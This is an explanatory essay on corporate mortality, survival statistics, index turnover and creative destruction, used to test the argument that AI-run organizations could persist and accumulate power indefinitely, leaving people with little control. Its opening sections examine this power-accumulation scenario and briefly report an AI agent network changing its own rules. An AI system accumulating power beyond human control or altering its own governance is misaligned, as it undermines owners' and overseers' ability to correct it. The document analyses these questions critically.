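# Firm mortality, creative destruction and whether AI-run organizations could persist indefinitely

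## Creative destruction and the argument about AI-run organizations

Creative destruction is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for the process in which new products, methods and firms displace old ones. People who worry little about the power of large companies often cite it, arguing that a dominant company eventually loses its power because a rival with something better takes its customers or a buyer absorbs it. Companies run by AI systems instead of human managers might break this pattern. In *Human Indignity* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described AI-controlled corporations as effectively immortal, and as growing more capable while they accumulate computing power and money. Whether he was right depends a good deal on why companies lose their power. Economists, sociologists and historians have collected evidence on that for decades, but nearly all of it is about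 organizations run by people.

### The firm as a legal person

A business corporation is a legal person, which means the law treats it as a single party, separate from the people who own it or work in it. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, a corporation can own property, borrow, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It can also found and manage other corporations. Its shareholders are not ordinarily liable for its debts, so they usually can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

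A corporation has no natural lifespan. The founders may write an end date into the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. If they don't, the Delaware Code gives the company "perpetual existence". The Laws of Delaware already contained this default in 1899. When an officer dies, the board or the bylaws provide a successor, and the company continues. Under the Delaware Code, even a failure to elect any officers does not dissolve the corporation.

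Ownership and control are separate in a corporation. Shareholders elect a board of directors, who must be natural persons (human beings), and the board oversees the officers who run the business day to day. Holders of a majority of the shares can, with some exceptions, remove directors without giving a reason. Shareholders must also consent to some major transactions, but Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board generally makes business decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. These duties respond to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which managers and staff act on the owners' behalf but have interests of their own.

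In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court called the corporation an "artificial being" and put immortality among its most important properties. He saw a practical benefit in this, because a changing series of people could hold property for one purpose without having to transfer it from one person to the next. Marshall denied that immortality gave a corporation political power, but he was deciding whether a college was part of the government, and his remark concerns legal status more than influence.

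Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Liggett v. Lee* in 1933, recalled an earlier American fear that the "perpetual life" of corporations, together with the capital they absorbed, would bring evils like those of mortmain. Mortmain, or "dead hand", refers to the land of medieval church bodies, which had no heirs because they never died. The historian Charles Beard described the same fear in *Corporations and Natural Rights*. When a person dies, the heirs divide the estate, but a corporation might keep adding to its wealth and power forever.

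Legal permission to exist forever doesn't guarantee that an organization will. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers counts corporations, churches and governments as artificial creatures. He calls them potentially immortal but says they can starve, merge with others or be devoured.

### Schumpeter's account of how firms fall

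In *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter (1950) objected that economists of his day studied how firms compete on price while treating products and methods as fixed. He thought this missed nearly everything important. He argued that the competition that matters comes from new commodities, technologies, sources of supply and types of organization, and that it strikes at existing firms' "foundations and their very lives". In retail, for example, the threat to a shopkeeper in the long run comes from department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets much more than from another shop of the same kind.

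Creative destruction is slow and uneven. Schumpeter wrote that innovations arrive in rushes separated by quieter spells, and that an observer has to judge the results over decades or centuries. Creative destruction also works as a threat. A firm alone in its field may behave as if it had rivals because it expects some to appear.

In Schumpeter's account, an incumbent, meaning a firm already established in its market, can keep its place for a long time as long as it keeps adopting or producing what is new. He gave the example of the American car industry, which many companies entered after about 1916. Most were gone by 1925, and three survivors came to hold more than 80 percent of sales. He thought these three were still under pressure, because any failure to keep improving their cars would attract new competitors.

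Bad management plays a small part in creative destruction. Schumpeter acknowledged that many firms that perish in a particular storm could have lived on "vigorously and usefully" if they had weathered it. Because this cause of failure does not depend on human weakness, replacing people with AI will not remove it.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical model of creative destruction in 1992, and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it. In their model, a company with a better product enters the market and the companies that sell the older one lose out. When it announced the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation if nobody manages the conflicts it creates.

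### Degrees of AI management

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make the managerial decisions, whether or not people own it or work in it. Organizations can be AI-run to different degrees, and a claim that holds at one degree may not hold at another.

In the mildest form, AI gives advice and people still make the decisions. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, expect managers to hand over parts of strategy-making to AI, such as competitor analysis and scenario planning. A company run this way still has mortal leaders and office politics, so it does not meet the definition just given.

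A larger step is for AI to manage human staff by assigning work, judging results and deciding whom to promote. The company is then no longer exposed to a chief executive's poor health or vanity, but it still depends on employees, who can resign and take their skills with them or quietly put their own interests ahead of the company's.

In the most extreme case, AI makes every decision below the owners, and there may be no human staff. Legal scholars have considered this possibility for some time. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), a survey of proposals for AI in the boardroom, reports Petrin's prediction of "fused management", in which a single AI unit replaces both the board and the managers beneath it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that owners could delegate even the broad monitoring of the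 business to machines. The directors' duties of loyalty and care would then matter less, because they govern human discretion and little of it would remain.

Current law is a partial obstacle to companies run entirely by AI. In Delaware, such a company would still need at least one human director, though nothing guarantees that this person would do more than sign documents. Responsibility for the company's actions is also unclear. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) rejects the comparison between corporate personhood and AI personhood because a corporation's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. Under full AI management, the shareholders would be the only humans to whom decisions could be traced.

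Small experiments with AI-run businesses have begun. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reports that in July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI planned to buy an online business for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations as human involvement shrank. By November the company had bought three small businesses and put a network of AI agents named Steve in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports mixed early results in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Monthly revenue rose by 127.7 percent at one business, while at another it was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. The third was too new to assess.

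In a familiar organizational failure, two of the agents passed a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to carry it out. Steve then changed its own rules and gained a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. Skyfall AI says a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, so this is not quite full AI management. A few months of trading at three tiny firms is also little evidence of whether such firms could persist for decades.

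### The argument in numbered steps

The case for expecting AI-run organizations to last, and to grow as they last, has four premises.

1. Large organizations lose power because they die or decline.
2. Much of this comes from human limits: leaders die, skill is lost, and staff pursue their own interests.
3. AI-run organizations lack those limits.
4. Competition and obsolescence would not remove AI-run organizations, or would only pass their power to other AI-run organizations.

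Conclusion: AI-run organizations could accumulate power indefinitely.

Yampolskiy's remark comes close to the argument's conclusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the fullest support for premise 3 in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs and which, unlike the human firms that the writer Gwern Branwen puzzled over, can copy what makes it good. Patel thinks such a company would no longer have a problem with employees working for something other than its profit. But he doesn't support the whole argument. He expects markets to go on selecting among firms, and he expects the principal-agent problem to get worse at the top, between AI executives who know everything about the business and outside shareholders who know almost nothing. He also gives his picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

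The word "much" in premise 2 leaves the quantity unspecified. Suppose a firm has the same chance of ending every year (its hazard rate), and human limits account for half of that chance. Removing them would double the firm's expected life. If they accounted for nine-tenths, removing them would make its expected life ten times as long, but still finite. The expected life would be unbounded only if human limits were the whole cause, so premise 4 must cover whatever share remains.

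Premise 4 joins two claims with "or", and they lead to different conclusions. If competition cannot remove an AI-run organization, a single company might accumulate power indefinitely. If competition only moves power from one AI-run organization to another, AI-run organizations as a class can keep their position even if no single company lasts long. The second claim is weaker and so easier to defend. It also raises a different worry, which is that people might not recover their share of control.

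Survival also does not guarantee growing power, because a small organization can last for centuries and stay small. To become more powerful, it must keep and reinvest its gains rather than pay them out to shareholders, lose them when competition lowers prices or pay them in tax. The premises also do not cover deliberate removal. Shareholders can replace a board, and Delaware's attorney general can bring proceedings to dissolve a corporation. An AI-run company that outlasted every competitor would still have to withstand these powers or win over the people who hold them.

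### The reassuring reply

The usual argument against AI-run firms lasting indefinitely is that new firms have always displaced old ones and will displace AI-run firms too. Schumpeter's mechanism lends this some support, since a better product takes customers away from a company whoever manages it. AI might even speed up the process. Chatterji and colleagues point out that what a machine has learned is stored in its model weights, the numbers set during training, and that copying the weights transfers the knowledge to another machine at no cost. If rivals can get equally good systems, none of them gains a lasting edge from intelligence alone. Chatterji and colleagues leave open who would benefit. Startups have no old workflows to rebuild, but large incumbents may have better access to computing power and closer relations with the companies that supply the models.

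As an induction from history, however, the reply has a weakness, because every firm in the long record had human managers. If those firms failed mainly because of new technology and competition, their history is a fairly good guide to how AI-run firms would fare. It is a poor guide if they failed mainly because founders died and worse managers succeeded them. The reply therefore depends on premise 2, just as the argument does.

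The reply also answers only one of the two claims in premise 4. AI-run firms could displace one another every few years, as the reply predicts, without any power returning to people. Schumpeter counted new types of organization among the forces that destroy incumbents, and the AI-run firm may be one such type, with human-run firms as the incumbents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has argued that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when everyone can temporarily make uncompetitive choices. A board that preferred human managers might be able to keep them only until a cheaper rival appeared.

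### What would count as evidence

The evidence relevant to premise 1 is how long firms survive, how they end, and how quickly the names change on fixed-length lists such as the Fortune 500 (their turnover). Researchers usually count an exit whenever a firm's separate existence ends, whether through bankruptcy or acquisition. A bankrupt company may leave very little behind. When a company is acquired, however, the buyer often gets its factories, patents and customers, and its shareholders get a large payment, so most of its power passes to others rather than disappearing.

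Premise 2 is harder to test because it requires separating human causes of failure from other causes, and failing companies also tend to lose their leaders and best staff. Sudden deaths of chief executives help, since their timing has little to do with the state of the business. Case histories of incumbents that missed a new technology can help show whether particular people were at fault or whether existing customers and investments constrained the company. Institutions that have replaced all their members many times show how far an organization can overcome human mortality without AI.

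Direct evidence on premise 3 is still at an early stage. It would come from groups of AI agents that work together for long periods, and from organizations that replace one AI model with a newer one and then check whether their goals and skills survived the change. An organization that lacks a human limit could still have other limits, so researchers should look for decay of any kind.

For premise 4, data on entry and market concentration can show how well incumbents already hold off challengers, and researchers can use economic models to explore what happens when both incumbents and challengers are AI-run. Ownership records are also relevant, because if the same families and funds hold shares in both the company that fails and the one that replaces it, counting dead firms will overstate how much power has changed hands.

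## How firms end, and whether the risk rises with age

Listed companies disappear through mergers and acquisitions far more often than through bankruptcy. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) attributes 45.1 percent of exits among North American listed companies between 1950 and 2009 to mergers and acquisitions, 4.5 percent to bankruptcy and 3.5 percent to liquidation. The claim that large companies lose power because they die therefore depends heavily on counting mergers and acquisitions as deaths.

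### What ends in each kind of exit

In an acquisition, the buyer may keep the company as a subsidiary, which preserves it as a legal entity, or merge it into its own business. Bankruptcy is a court process for a company that cannot pay its debts, and it does not always close the business. In a reorganization, the company keeps trading while the court reduces its debts, and the creditors often become its new owners. Liquidation means selling everything, paying the creditors and giving the owners whatever is left. A company goes private when a buyer, often an investment fund, purchases all its shares and takes them off the stock exchange. Losing rank, such as dropping off a list of the 500 largest firms, does not end a company and can happen while it is still growing.

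| Event | Legal person | Staff and products | Control | Owners' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Often survives as a subsidiary | Mostly continue, with some cuts | Passes to the buyer | Becomes cash or shares in the buyer |
| Reorganization in bankruptcy | Usually survives | Partly continue | Often passes to creditors | Mostly lost |
| Liquidation | Ends | End, unless a buyer of the assets keeps them | Ends | Lost if debts exceed assets |
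| Going private | Survives | Continue | Passes to the new owners | Becomes cash |
| Loss of rank | Survives | Continue | Unchanged | May rise or fall |

Gillette was a healthy company that ended by acquisition. It was profitable and its razors led their market when Procter & Gamble agreed in January 2005 to buy it for about $57 billion in shares. Gillette's shareholders received 0.975 of a Procter & Gamble share for each share they held, so they became part-owners of the combined company. Procter & Gamble planned to cut about 6,000 jobs, roughly 4 percent of the combined workforce, and went on selling razors under the Gillette name. Gillette lost little beyond its independent board and its stock market listing.

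The investment bank Bear Stearns ended very differently from Gillette, though a database of exits would list both as acquisitions. In March 2008 its lenders withdrew their money, and within days JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it for $2 a share, with financial support from the Federal Reserve. JPMorgan later raised the price to $10, but the shares had traded above $170 early in 2007. The owners lost nearly everything and thousands of employees lost their jobs, while JPMorgan acquired the bank's trading business and its headquarters.

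Some failures are therefore recorded as acquisitions, and others fall into vaguer categories. Daepp and colleagues could classify 28 percent of exits only as "other" and 15.2 percent only as "unlisted". *Corporate Aging and Takeover Risk* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2015), which studied 10,219 US listed firms between 1978 and 2009, used a broader definition of failure. It included bankruptcies, liquidations, and firms that an exchange removed because, for example, their share price or total value had fallen too low. On that definition, failures made up 28 percent of exits and takeovers 55 percent, so counting only bankruptcies considerably understates how often firms fail.

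The mix of reasons for delisting also changes from year to year. In *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?*, Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues (2025) found that mergers were the leading reason for leaving US exchanges in almost every year from 1975 to 2023. The exceptions include 2009, after the financial crisis, and the end of the period, when many firms that had listed in 2020 and 2021 did badly. Few companies choose to delist on their own, but more go private than that number suggests, because acquisition vehicles, private companies with no business of their own, have made more than a fifth of all acquisitions in almost every year since 2003.

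### Survival functions and hazard rates

Suppose a thousand firms start on the same day. The survival function, S(t), is the share of them that still exist after t years. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the yearly rate at which the firms that have lasted until t are exiting at that moment. The two are linked by

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t),

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve. If the hazard rate is the same at every age, this gives

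S(t) = exp(−λt), with half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ.

At a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, half of the firms are gone after 6.9 years and half of the rest after another 6.9. A firm that has lasted fifty years is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. A rising hazard would mean that firms age somewhat like people, and a falling hazard would mean that they become safer as they get older.

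The size of a firm's yearly risk of ending matters at least as much as whether that risk rises or falls with age. A company with a constant 5.8 percent risk of ending each year would have only an even chance of lasting twelve years.

Firms that are still alive when the records stop make λ harder to estimate. Statisticians call these firms censored, because their lifespans are known to exceed a certain number of years, but not by how much. Leaving them out makes firms look much more fragile than they are. For example, suppose a researcher follows three firms for ten years, and one exits after two years, another exits after six, and the third survives. Dropping the survivor leaves two exits in eight years of firm life, a hazard of 0.25 per year. Including the survivor's ten years gives two exits in eighteen years, or 0.11 per year.

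### The half-life of a listed company

Daepp and colleagues studied 26,561 companies from Compustat, a database of company accounts, after removing firms that never reported any sales. They dated a firm's "birth" to the year it first reported sales in the database and its "death" to the year it stopped. Age in their study is thus closer to time on the stock market than to time since founding, which can be much longer. In the sample that Loderer and Waelchli used, the average firm had been listed for 17 years but incorporated for 34. The Daepp study also leaves out companies that failed before they could list.

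Daepp and colleagues estimated the half-life of firms in four ways. They first used only firms that were born and died within the observation period. As they lengthened that period, the half-life they got by fitting an exponential curve levelled off at about 7 years. They knew this was too low because the sample left out firms that outlived the period. Among firms that entered in 1975, it took almost 12 years for half to disappear.

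The next method, maximum likelihood, finds the constant hazard that makes the observed data most probable. Here, as in the three-firm example, that hazard is the number of exits divided by the total years that all firms lived. The estimate was 0.058 per year, or a half-life of 11.9 years.

The last two methods don't assume a constant hazard. The Kaplan–Meier estimator calculates the fraction of firms reaching each year of age that survived that year, then multiplies these fractions together. The Nelson–Aalen estimator adds up the yearly hazards and converts the total into a survival curve. Daepp and colleagues then fitted exponential curves to the results and obtained half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years.

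Exponential curves fitted well in each broad sector, and also when the researchers separated mergers from other exits. They concluded that a listed company's risk of exit is roughly independent of its age, and that listed companies have a typical half-life of about a decade. Firms that started larger tended to last longer.

Two features of the data complicate this conclusion. Almost no firms in Compustat die before about 1970, which probably means that the database's compilers left out many companies that had already vanished. When Daepp and colleagues restricted the analysis to 1975–2009, the half-lives changed by less than two years, so this bias seems to matter little for the main result. The other complication is that the curves fitted to the Kaplan–Meier and Nelson–Aalen results do not fall to zero. The Kaplan–Meier curve for the full period has the form

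share exited by age t = 0.925 × (1 − exp(−0.074t)),

which leaves 7.5 percent of firms alive however large t becomes. For 1975–2009 the surviving fraction is 23.5 percent. It depends so much on the period chosen because it partly reflects where the records stop, and it is no proof that some firms are immortal. But a curve with a surviving fraction doesn't have a constant hazard either. The formula above implies a yearly risk of about 6.8 percent at the start and 4.2 percent after thirty years. Daepp and colleagues themselves say that more firms may have extremely long lives than a constant hazard would predict.

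### Why the curves cannot be extended to a century

All four estimates give a half-life between 7 and 12 years, which is reasonably close, but the fitted curves differ widely in the distant future. The last column below shows the value of each curve at t = 100.

| Method | λ per year | Half-life in years | Implied survival to 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only firms that exited in the period | 0.099 | 7.0 | 0.005% |
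| Maximum likelihood | 0.058 | 11.9 | 0.3% |
| Kaplan–Meier, with surviving fraction | 0.074 | 10.5 | 7.6% |
| Nelson–Aalen, with surviving fraction | 0.072 | 10.8 | 8.0% |

The highest figure is about 1,600 times the lowest. Small differences in λ compound over a century, and the surviving fraction hardly affects the half-life but almost entirely determines the figure after a century.

Daepp and colleagues extrapolated from their data using an annual hazard rate (λ) of 0.1, and calculated that if the world had 100 million companies like those they studied, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. With their own maximum-likelihood value of 0.058, the same calculation gives about 300,000 companies that reach 100 and about 900 that reach 200. They acknowledge that the existence of companies several centuries old may conflict with their result. Sixty years of records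 cannot show how many companies last several hundred years, and they are even weaker evidence about whether a new kind of organization could last indefinitely.

### Four theories of how risk changes with age

Before Daepp and colleagues, sociologists had proposed several ways in which age might affect an organization's chances. They call each one a liability.

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described the liability of newness, the idea that an organization's risk of failure is highest at the beginning and falls with age. People in a new organization must learn unfamiliar roles and work out how to cooperate, and the organization has no settled relationships with customers.

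Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler modified this in 1990 after studying businesses in West Germany. They found a "liability of adolescence". Firms were fairly safe just after founding, because they could live on their initial capital even if trade was poor. The risk rose as that money ran out, then declined again. Daepp and colleagues found a similar pattern among listed companies, with fewer dying in the first few years than expected from an exponential curve. A company that has just sold shares to the public also has new capital.

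Two further theories predict that risk eventually rises with age. Under the liability of senescence, an organization decays from within as rules and stale business relationships accumulate and make change harder. Under the liability of obsolescence, the organization may work as well as ever, or better, but its environment changes and no longer suits its strengths. In a stable industry, where little changes outside the firm, only senescence would raise the risk of failure.

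Senescence and obsolescence have different implications for AI-run companies. If vested interests and habit among human staff cause senescence, replacing those staff with AI might remove some of it. Obsolescence, like Schumpeter's creative destruction, would still threaten an AI-run company unless AI made it much better at changing direction.

The evidence for these later liabilities comes mostly from studies of single industries. In 1994 David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan found that older credit unions in New York City were more likely to fail than younger ones of the same size. In 2000 Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart found that older semiconductor and biotechnology companies innovated more, but that their inventions were further from the current state of the technology. That fits obsolescence well, although they studied the companies' inventions rather than their survival.

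The credit union result applies to organizations of a given size, which matters because organizations that survive tend to grow, and larger organizations are safer. Comparing only organizations of equal size removes one of the main benefits of getting older but keeps the drawbacks. This can help isolate senescence, but it does not show that an old firm is in more danger overall than a young one. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether they control for size, because age often appears to raise the risk when they do and lower it when they don't.

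### How differences between firms can hide ageing

Individual firms may age even if the hazard in a large dataset is flat or falling. Suppose half of all new firms are fragile, with a constant hazard of 20 percent a year, and the other half are robust, with a constant hazard of 2 percent. The average hazard starts at 11 percent. The fragile firms disappear quickly, so most of the firms left after ten years are robust, and the average falls to 4.6 percent by then and to 2.5 percent after twenty years. Firms would appear to have become better at surviving, although each firm's hazard stayed the same.

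The same process can conceal real deterioration. Let each firm have a multiplier z, which is high for fragile firms and low for robust ones, and let its hazard at age t be

z × λ × exp(λt).

Every firm's risk now rises exponentially with age. A firm with multiplier z survives to age t with probability exp(−z(exp(λt) − 1)). If the multipliers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, averaging over all firms gives

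S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(λt) − 1) = exp(−λt).

This is exactly the survival curve for a constant hazard. With λ = 0.058, each firm's risk would double about every twelve years, but the risk in the pooled data would stay at 5.8 percent. The example is artificial, and the match is perfect only because of the distribution chosen. Still, it shows that the main result of Daepp and colleagues is compatible with either no ageing or quite rapid ageing cancelled out by the early loss of weak firms.

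Loderer and Waelchli tried to deal with this problem in their study of takeovers by fitting statistical models that allow for hidden differences between firms, using two different assumptions about how those differences are distributed. The estimated effect of age barely changed. Takeover risk fell as firms got older, even after adjustment for size, profitability, growth and many other traits. For an otherwise average firm, the yearly chance of takeover was 4.8 percent at age 5 and 3.9 percent at age 25.

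The risk of financial failure also fell with age. Much of that decline seems to come from traits that go with age, since the estimated effect shrank by more than two-thirds once Loderer and Waelchli accounted for size, profits, volatility and other characteristics. They don't report the tests for hidden differences between firms that they ran for takeovers, so the result for failure is less secure.

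### Evidence from new businesses and very old ones

Among ordinary new businesses, the risk falls with age. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows 569,419 American business establishments that opened that month. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or factory, so a large company closing a branch counts as an exit here. About 20 percent closed in the first year. Among those still open, the closure rate fell to 14 percent in the second year, 6 percent in the tenth and about 4 percent in the twenty-third, although it rose during the recession of 2008–2009. In 2017, 18 percent of the original establishments were still open, compared with the roughly 0.5 percent that would have remained if the first-year rate had continued.

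Ten-year survival rates have been stable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34.7 percent of the establishments that opened in 2013 were still open ten years later, compared with 33.6 percent of those that opened in 1994. The rate varies a good deal by industry. It was 50.5 percent in agriculture and forestry, 29.1 percent in information, and 24.5 percent in mining and oil and gas extraction.

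Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years in market*, compared nine mathematical models of the risk of death in a business's first five years, using data on US establishments from 1977 to 2016. They also found that the risk declines with age, although in some years it can rise during the first months. That exception looks like a brief form of the liability of adolescence.

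It is less clear whether the risk rises again later. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012) finds that in West Germany between 1975 and 2006, exit rates were high for establishments up to five years old, fell to a minimum, and then rose. The American data show no such rise so far. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that about 13 percent of businesses last three decades. Since about 20 percent of the 1994 group were open after twenty years, this implies a closure rate of roughly 4 percent a year in the third decade, about the same as at the end of the second.

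In *On the Mortality of Companies*, Richmond and Roehner (2022) make the boldest claim for ageing, arguing that company mortality follows the human pattern, falling for the first 20 to 30 years and then rising exponentially. They use large American datasets for young firms, but their evidence on old ones comes from just 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, in 1984 and were missing by 2021. This selection could produce the rise by itself. They left out the companies that survived, so every company in the sample had to die at some point. Companies also had to exist in 1984 to be included, so one founded in 1750, for example, could not have died in its first two hundred years. Its early life then looks very safe and its old age very dangerous. Richmond and Roehner recognize that the sample is small and call for larger ones. For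 now, their finding is weak evidence against a flat or falling risk.

Claims that corporate mortality has soared also need care. *Competing on the Rate of Learning*, an article from the consulting firm BCG, reports that almost a tenth of public companies "fail" each year, four times the rate in 1965. In the Loderer and Waelchli sample, 7.7 percent of firms exited each year for any reason, but only about 2.2 percent failed. A figure near 10 percent is therefore plausible for all exits, including profitable sales, but much too high for failure in the ordinary sense. The comparison with 1965 may also be misleading if the data resemble Compustat, where so few early deaths appear.

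Counts of firms can also mislead because survivors tend to be large, so old businesses can employ a large share of workers even when new ones close at a high rate. The American establishments that lasted from 1994 to 2017 were 18 percent of the original group, but they employed 56 percent as many people as the whole group had at the start. Their average size had grown from 9.1 employees in 1995 to 22.7. The Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* reports that in March 2025, establishments that had opened before March 1993 made up 14 percent of private establishments in the United States and employed 38 percent of the workers.

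### Why firms are bought

Size protects a company from failure but not from takeover. Loderer and Waelchli found that, with other traits held constant, a firm one standard deviation larger than its industry's average had roughly half the odds of failing but about 9 percent higher odds of being taken over. A large, solvent company is therefore most likely to lose its independence through a sale. However, the study doesn't examine the very largest companies separately, and few buyers could afford them.

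The evidence is mixed for the traditional theory that takeovers discipline bad managers. In this theory, a poorly run company becomes cheap, and a buyer steps in to run it better. Firms with slow sales growth and low market values relative to book value were more likely targets. But profitable firms were no less likely to be targets, and firms whose shares had recently done well were more likely to attract a buyer, though some of the rise in share prices may have come from investors who expected a bid. Buyers also preferred firms with a narrow range of business, and firms that resembled others in their industry in size, products and valuation. Takeovers came in waves and were more common when the economy was growing. Much of this looks more like companies seeking a good fit than like the removal of failures.

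Older firms face a lower risk of takeover, even though they tend to perform worse. This is a puzzle for the discipline theory, because if takeovers mainly corrected bad management, old firms should attract more bids. Loderer and Waelchli (2009), in *Firm Age and Performance*, found that profitability and research spending fall as firms age, while costs rise. In the 2015 study, they tested whether managers of old firms were fending off buyers, and found that these firms tended to remove their legal defences against takeover. They favour the explanation that old firms are hard to absorb. They measured rigidity in a firm's costs, investment, products and organization, and found more of it in older firms. No single measure accounted for the effect of age, but the effect disappeared when they included all the measures together.

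Takeover rates during industry downturns support this explanation. When an industry was in distress, an old firm's yearly chance of takeover dropped from 3.7 to 1.7 percent, while a young firm's did not change. The old firm's risk of financial failure more than doubled. Old companies may thus remain independent partly because buyers don't want the trouble of integrating them. An AI-run company with well-documented procedures and no office culture to merge might be much easier to absorb. It could then be more likely to be taken over than a human-run company of the same age, even if it was less likely to fail.

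Some acquisitions have a directly human cause. Becker's Hospital Review's *CEOs at Age 65 More Likely to Accept Takeover Bids, Study Suggests* describes research in which the chance of a sale rose to 5.8 percent when the chief executive was between 64 and 66. That was a 32 percent increase in the odds, which implies a chance of about 4.5 percent otherwise. The researchers suggest that executives close to retirement are more willing to accept a bid. The effect was much weaker in companies with better governance, for instance where directors and large shareholders owned more of the stock. An AI chief executive would not retire at 65, but these figures suggest that removing this motive would prevent only about a quarter of the sales that happen when chief executives are between 64 and 66.

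Acquisitions have also helped make listed US companies fewer and larger. *The U.S. listing gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015) attributes the high rate of exits from US exchanges after 1996 to an unusually high rate of acquisitions. The number of listed US firms fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,315 in 2023, while their average market value, in 2023 dollars, rose from $2.05 billion to $11.35 billion. Rising share prices and a shortage of small new listings contributed to that increase, as did mergers, which combine companies into larger ones.

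## Turnover among the largest firms

A company can leave the S&P 500 or the Fortune 500 without closing, shrinking or even changing hands, so turnover on these lists is weaker evidence about corporate power than it seems. People who argue that no large company stays powerful for long often cite this turnover. In a version of the argument that Free Market Alternative (2018) republished, the evidence for creative destruction is that only 53 companies appeared on the Fortune 500 in both 1955 and 2018.

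### How companies join and leave the lists

*Fortune* magazine ranks American companies by revenue and lists the top 500 each year.

A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices chooses the members of the S&P 500, a stock market index. Candidates must meet thresholds for size, earnings and ease of trading, but the committee also considers the balance between sectors, so meeting them does not guarantee a place, according to S&P Global. In June 2025 the committee passed over 27 eligible companies, including the car dealer Carvana (Refinitiv, 2025). Existing members don't have to keep meeting the criteria, because the committee tries to avoid turnover where it can. The turnover rate therefore depends partly on how long the committee keeps companies that no longer qualify.

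Preston's *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant* (2025) reports that about 70 percent of deletions from the S&P 500 since 1995 followed mergers and other corporate events. ETF Trends notes that the buyer is usually in the index too. When it is, the acquired business stays in the S&P 500 under another company's name.

Other companies leave the S&P 500 because their market value has fallen. The electronics retailer RadioShack was removed for this reason in 2011 (Joe Green Notebook, *Perry with Charts on Creative Destruction*, 2014) but did not file for bankruptcy until 2015. Macy's and Kohl's dropped out in 2020 and went on running department stores. In September 2025, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) replaced Charter Communications with Uber in the S&P 100, an index of very large companies, but kept Charter in the S&P 500.

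### Turning replacements into years

If a list always has N names and R of them change each year, then in a steady state

mean tenure = N / R.

If a list of N companies replaces R of them each year, then over Y years it contains N × Y company-years of membership, divided among about R × Y stays. The average stay is therefore N / R years. The S&P 500 lost 23 companies in 2011, and at that rate the average stay would be 500 / 23, or about 22 years.

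This number is calculated like a life expectancy based on one year's deaths. It is the average time a company would stay on the list if that year's rate of departures continued forever, even if no company has actually stayed that long. It also measures time on the list rather than a company's lifespan, and a company may be a century old when it joins.

A single unusual year can change the implied tenure substantially. Grayline Group's *Transformation is Rare* counts 28 changes to the S&P 500 in 2015, which implies a tenure of 18 years, and 18 changes in 2020, which implies 28 years. The durability of large companies surely did not increase by more than half in five years.

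Averaging over several years reduces the effect of a merger wave but does not remove it. Suppose a list of 500 companies normally has 20 replacements a year, which implies an average tenure of 25 years, and a merger boom doubles that number for three years. Over a seven-year window that includes the boom, replacements average 28.6 a year and tenure appears to fall to 17.5 years. It returns to 25 once the boom is outside the window. A rule change can have a larger effect. If the compilers of the same list changed the eligibility rules and replaced an extra 100 companies in one year, the seven-year figure would drop to 14.6 years without any change in the companies themselves.

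### The Innosight series

The most quoted numbers on tenure come from the consulting firm Innosight, which put the average stay in the S&P 500 at 33 years in 1965 and 20 years in 1990, and forecast 14 years by 2026. The idea goes back to *Creative Destruction* (Foster and Kaplan, 2001), which gave an average of 65 years for the original Standard and Poor's index of 90 companies and 10 years for the S&P 500 in 1998. Innosight has since published several editions of its estimates. An early one, reproduced in Joe Green Notebook, starts with 61 years in 1958, and the 2018 edition, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2020), forecasts 12 years by 2027. The last column of the table divides 500 by each tenure.

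| Year | Tenure in years | Edition | Implied replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 61 | Early | 8 |
| 1965 | 33 | 2016 | 15 |
| 1980 | 25 | Early | 20 |
| 1990 | 20 | 2016 | 25 |
| 2011 | 18 | Early | 28 |
| 2016 | 24 | 2018 | 21 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 14 | 2016 | 36 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 12 | 2018 | 42 |

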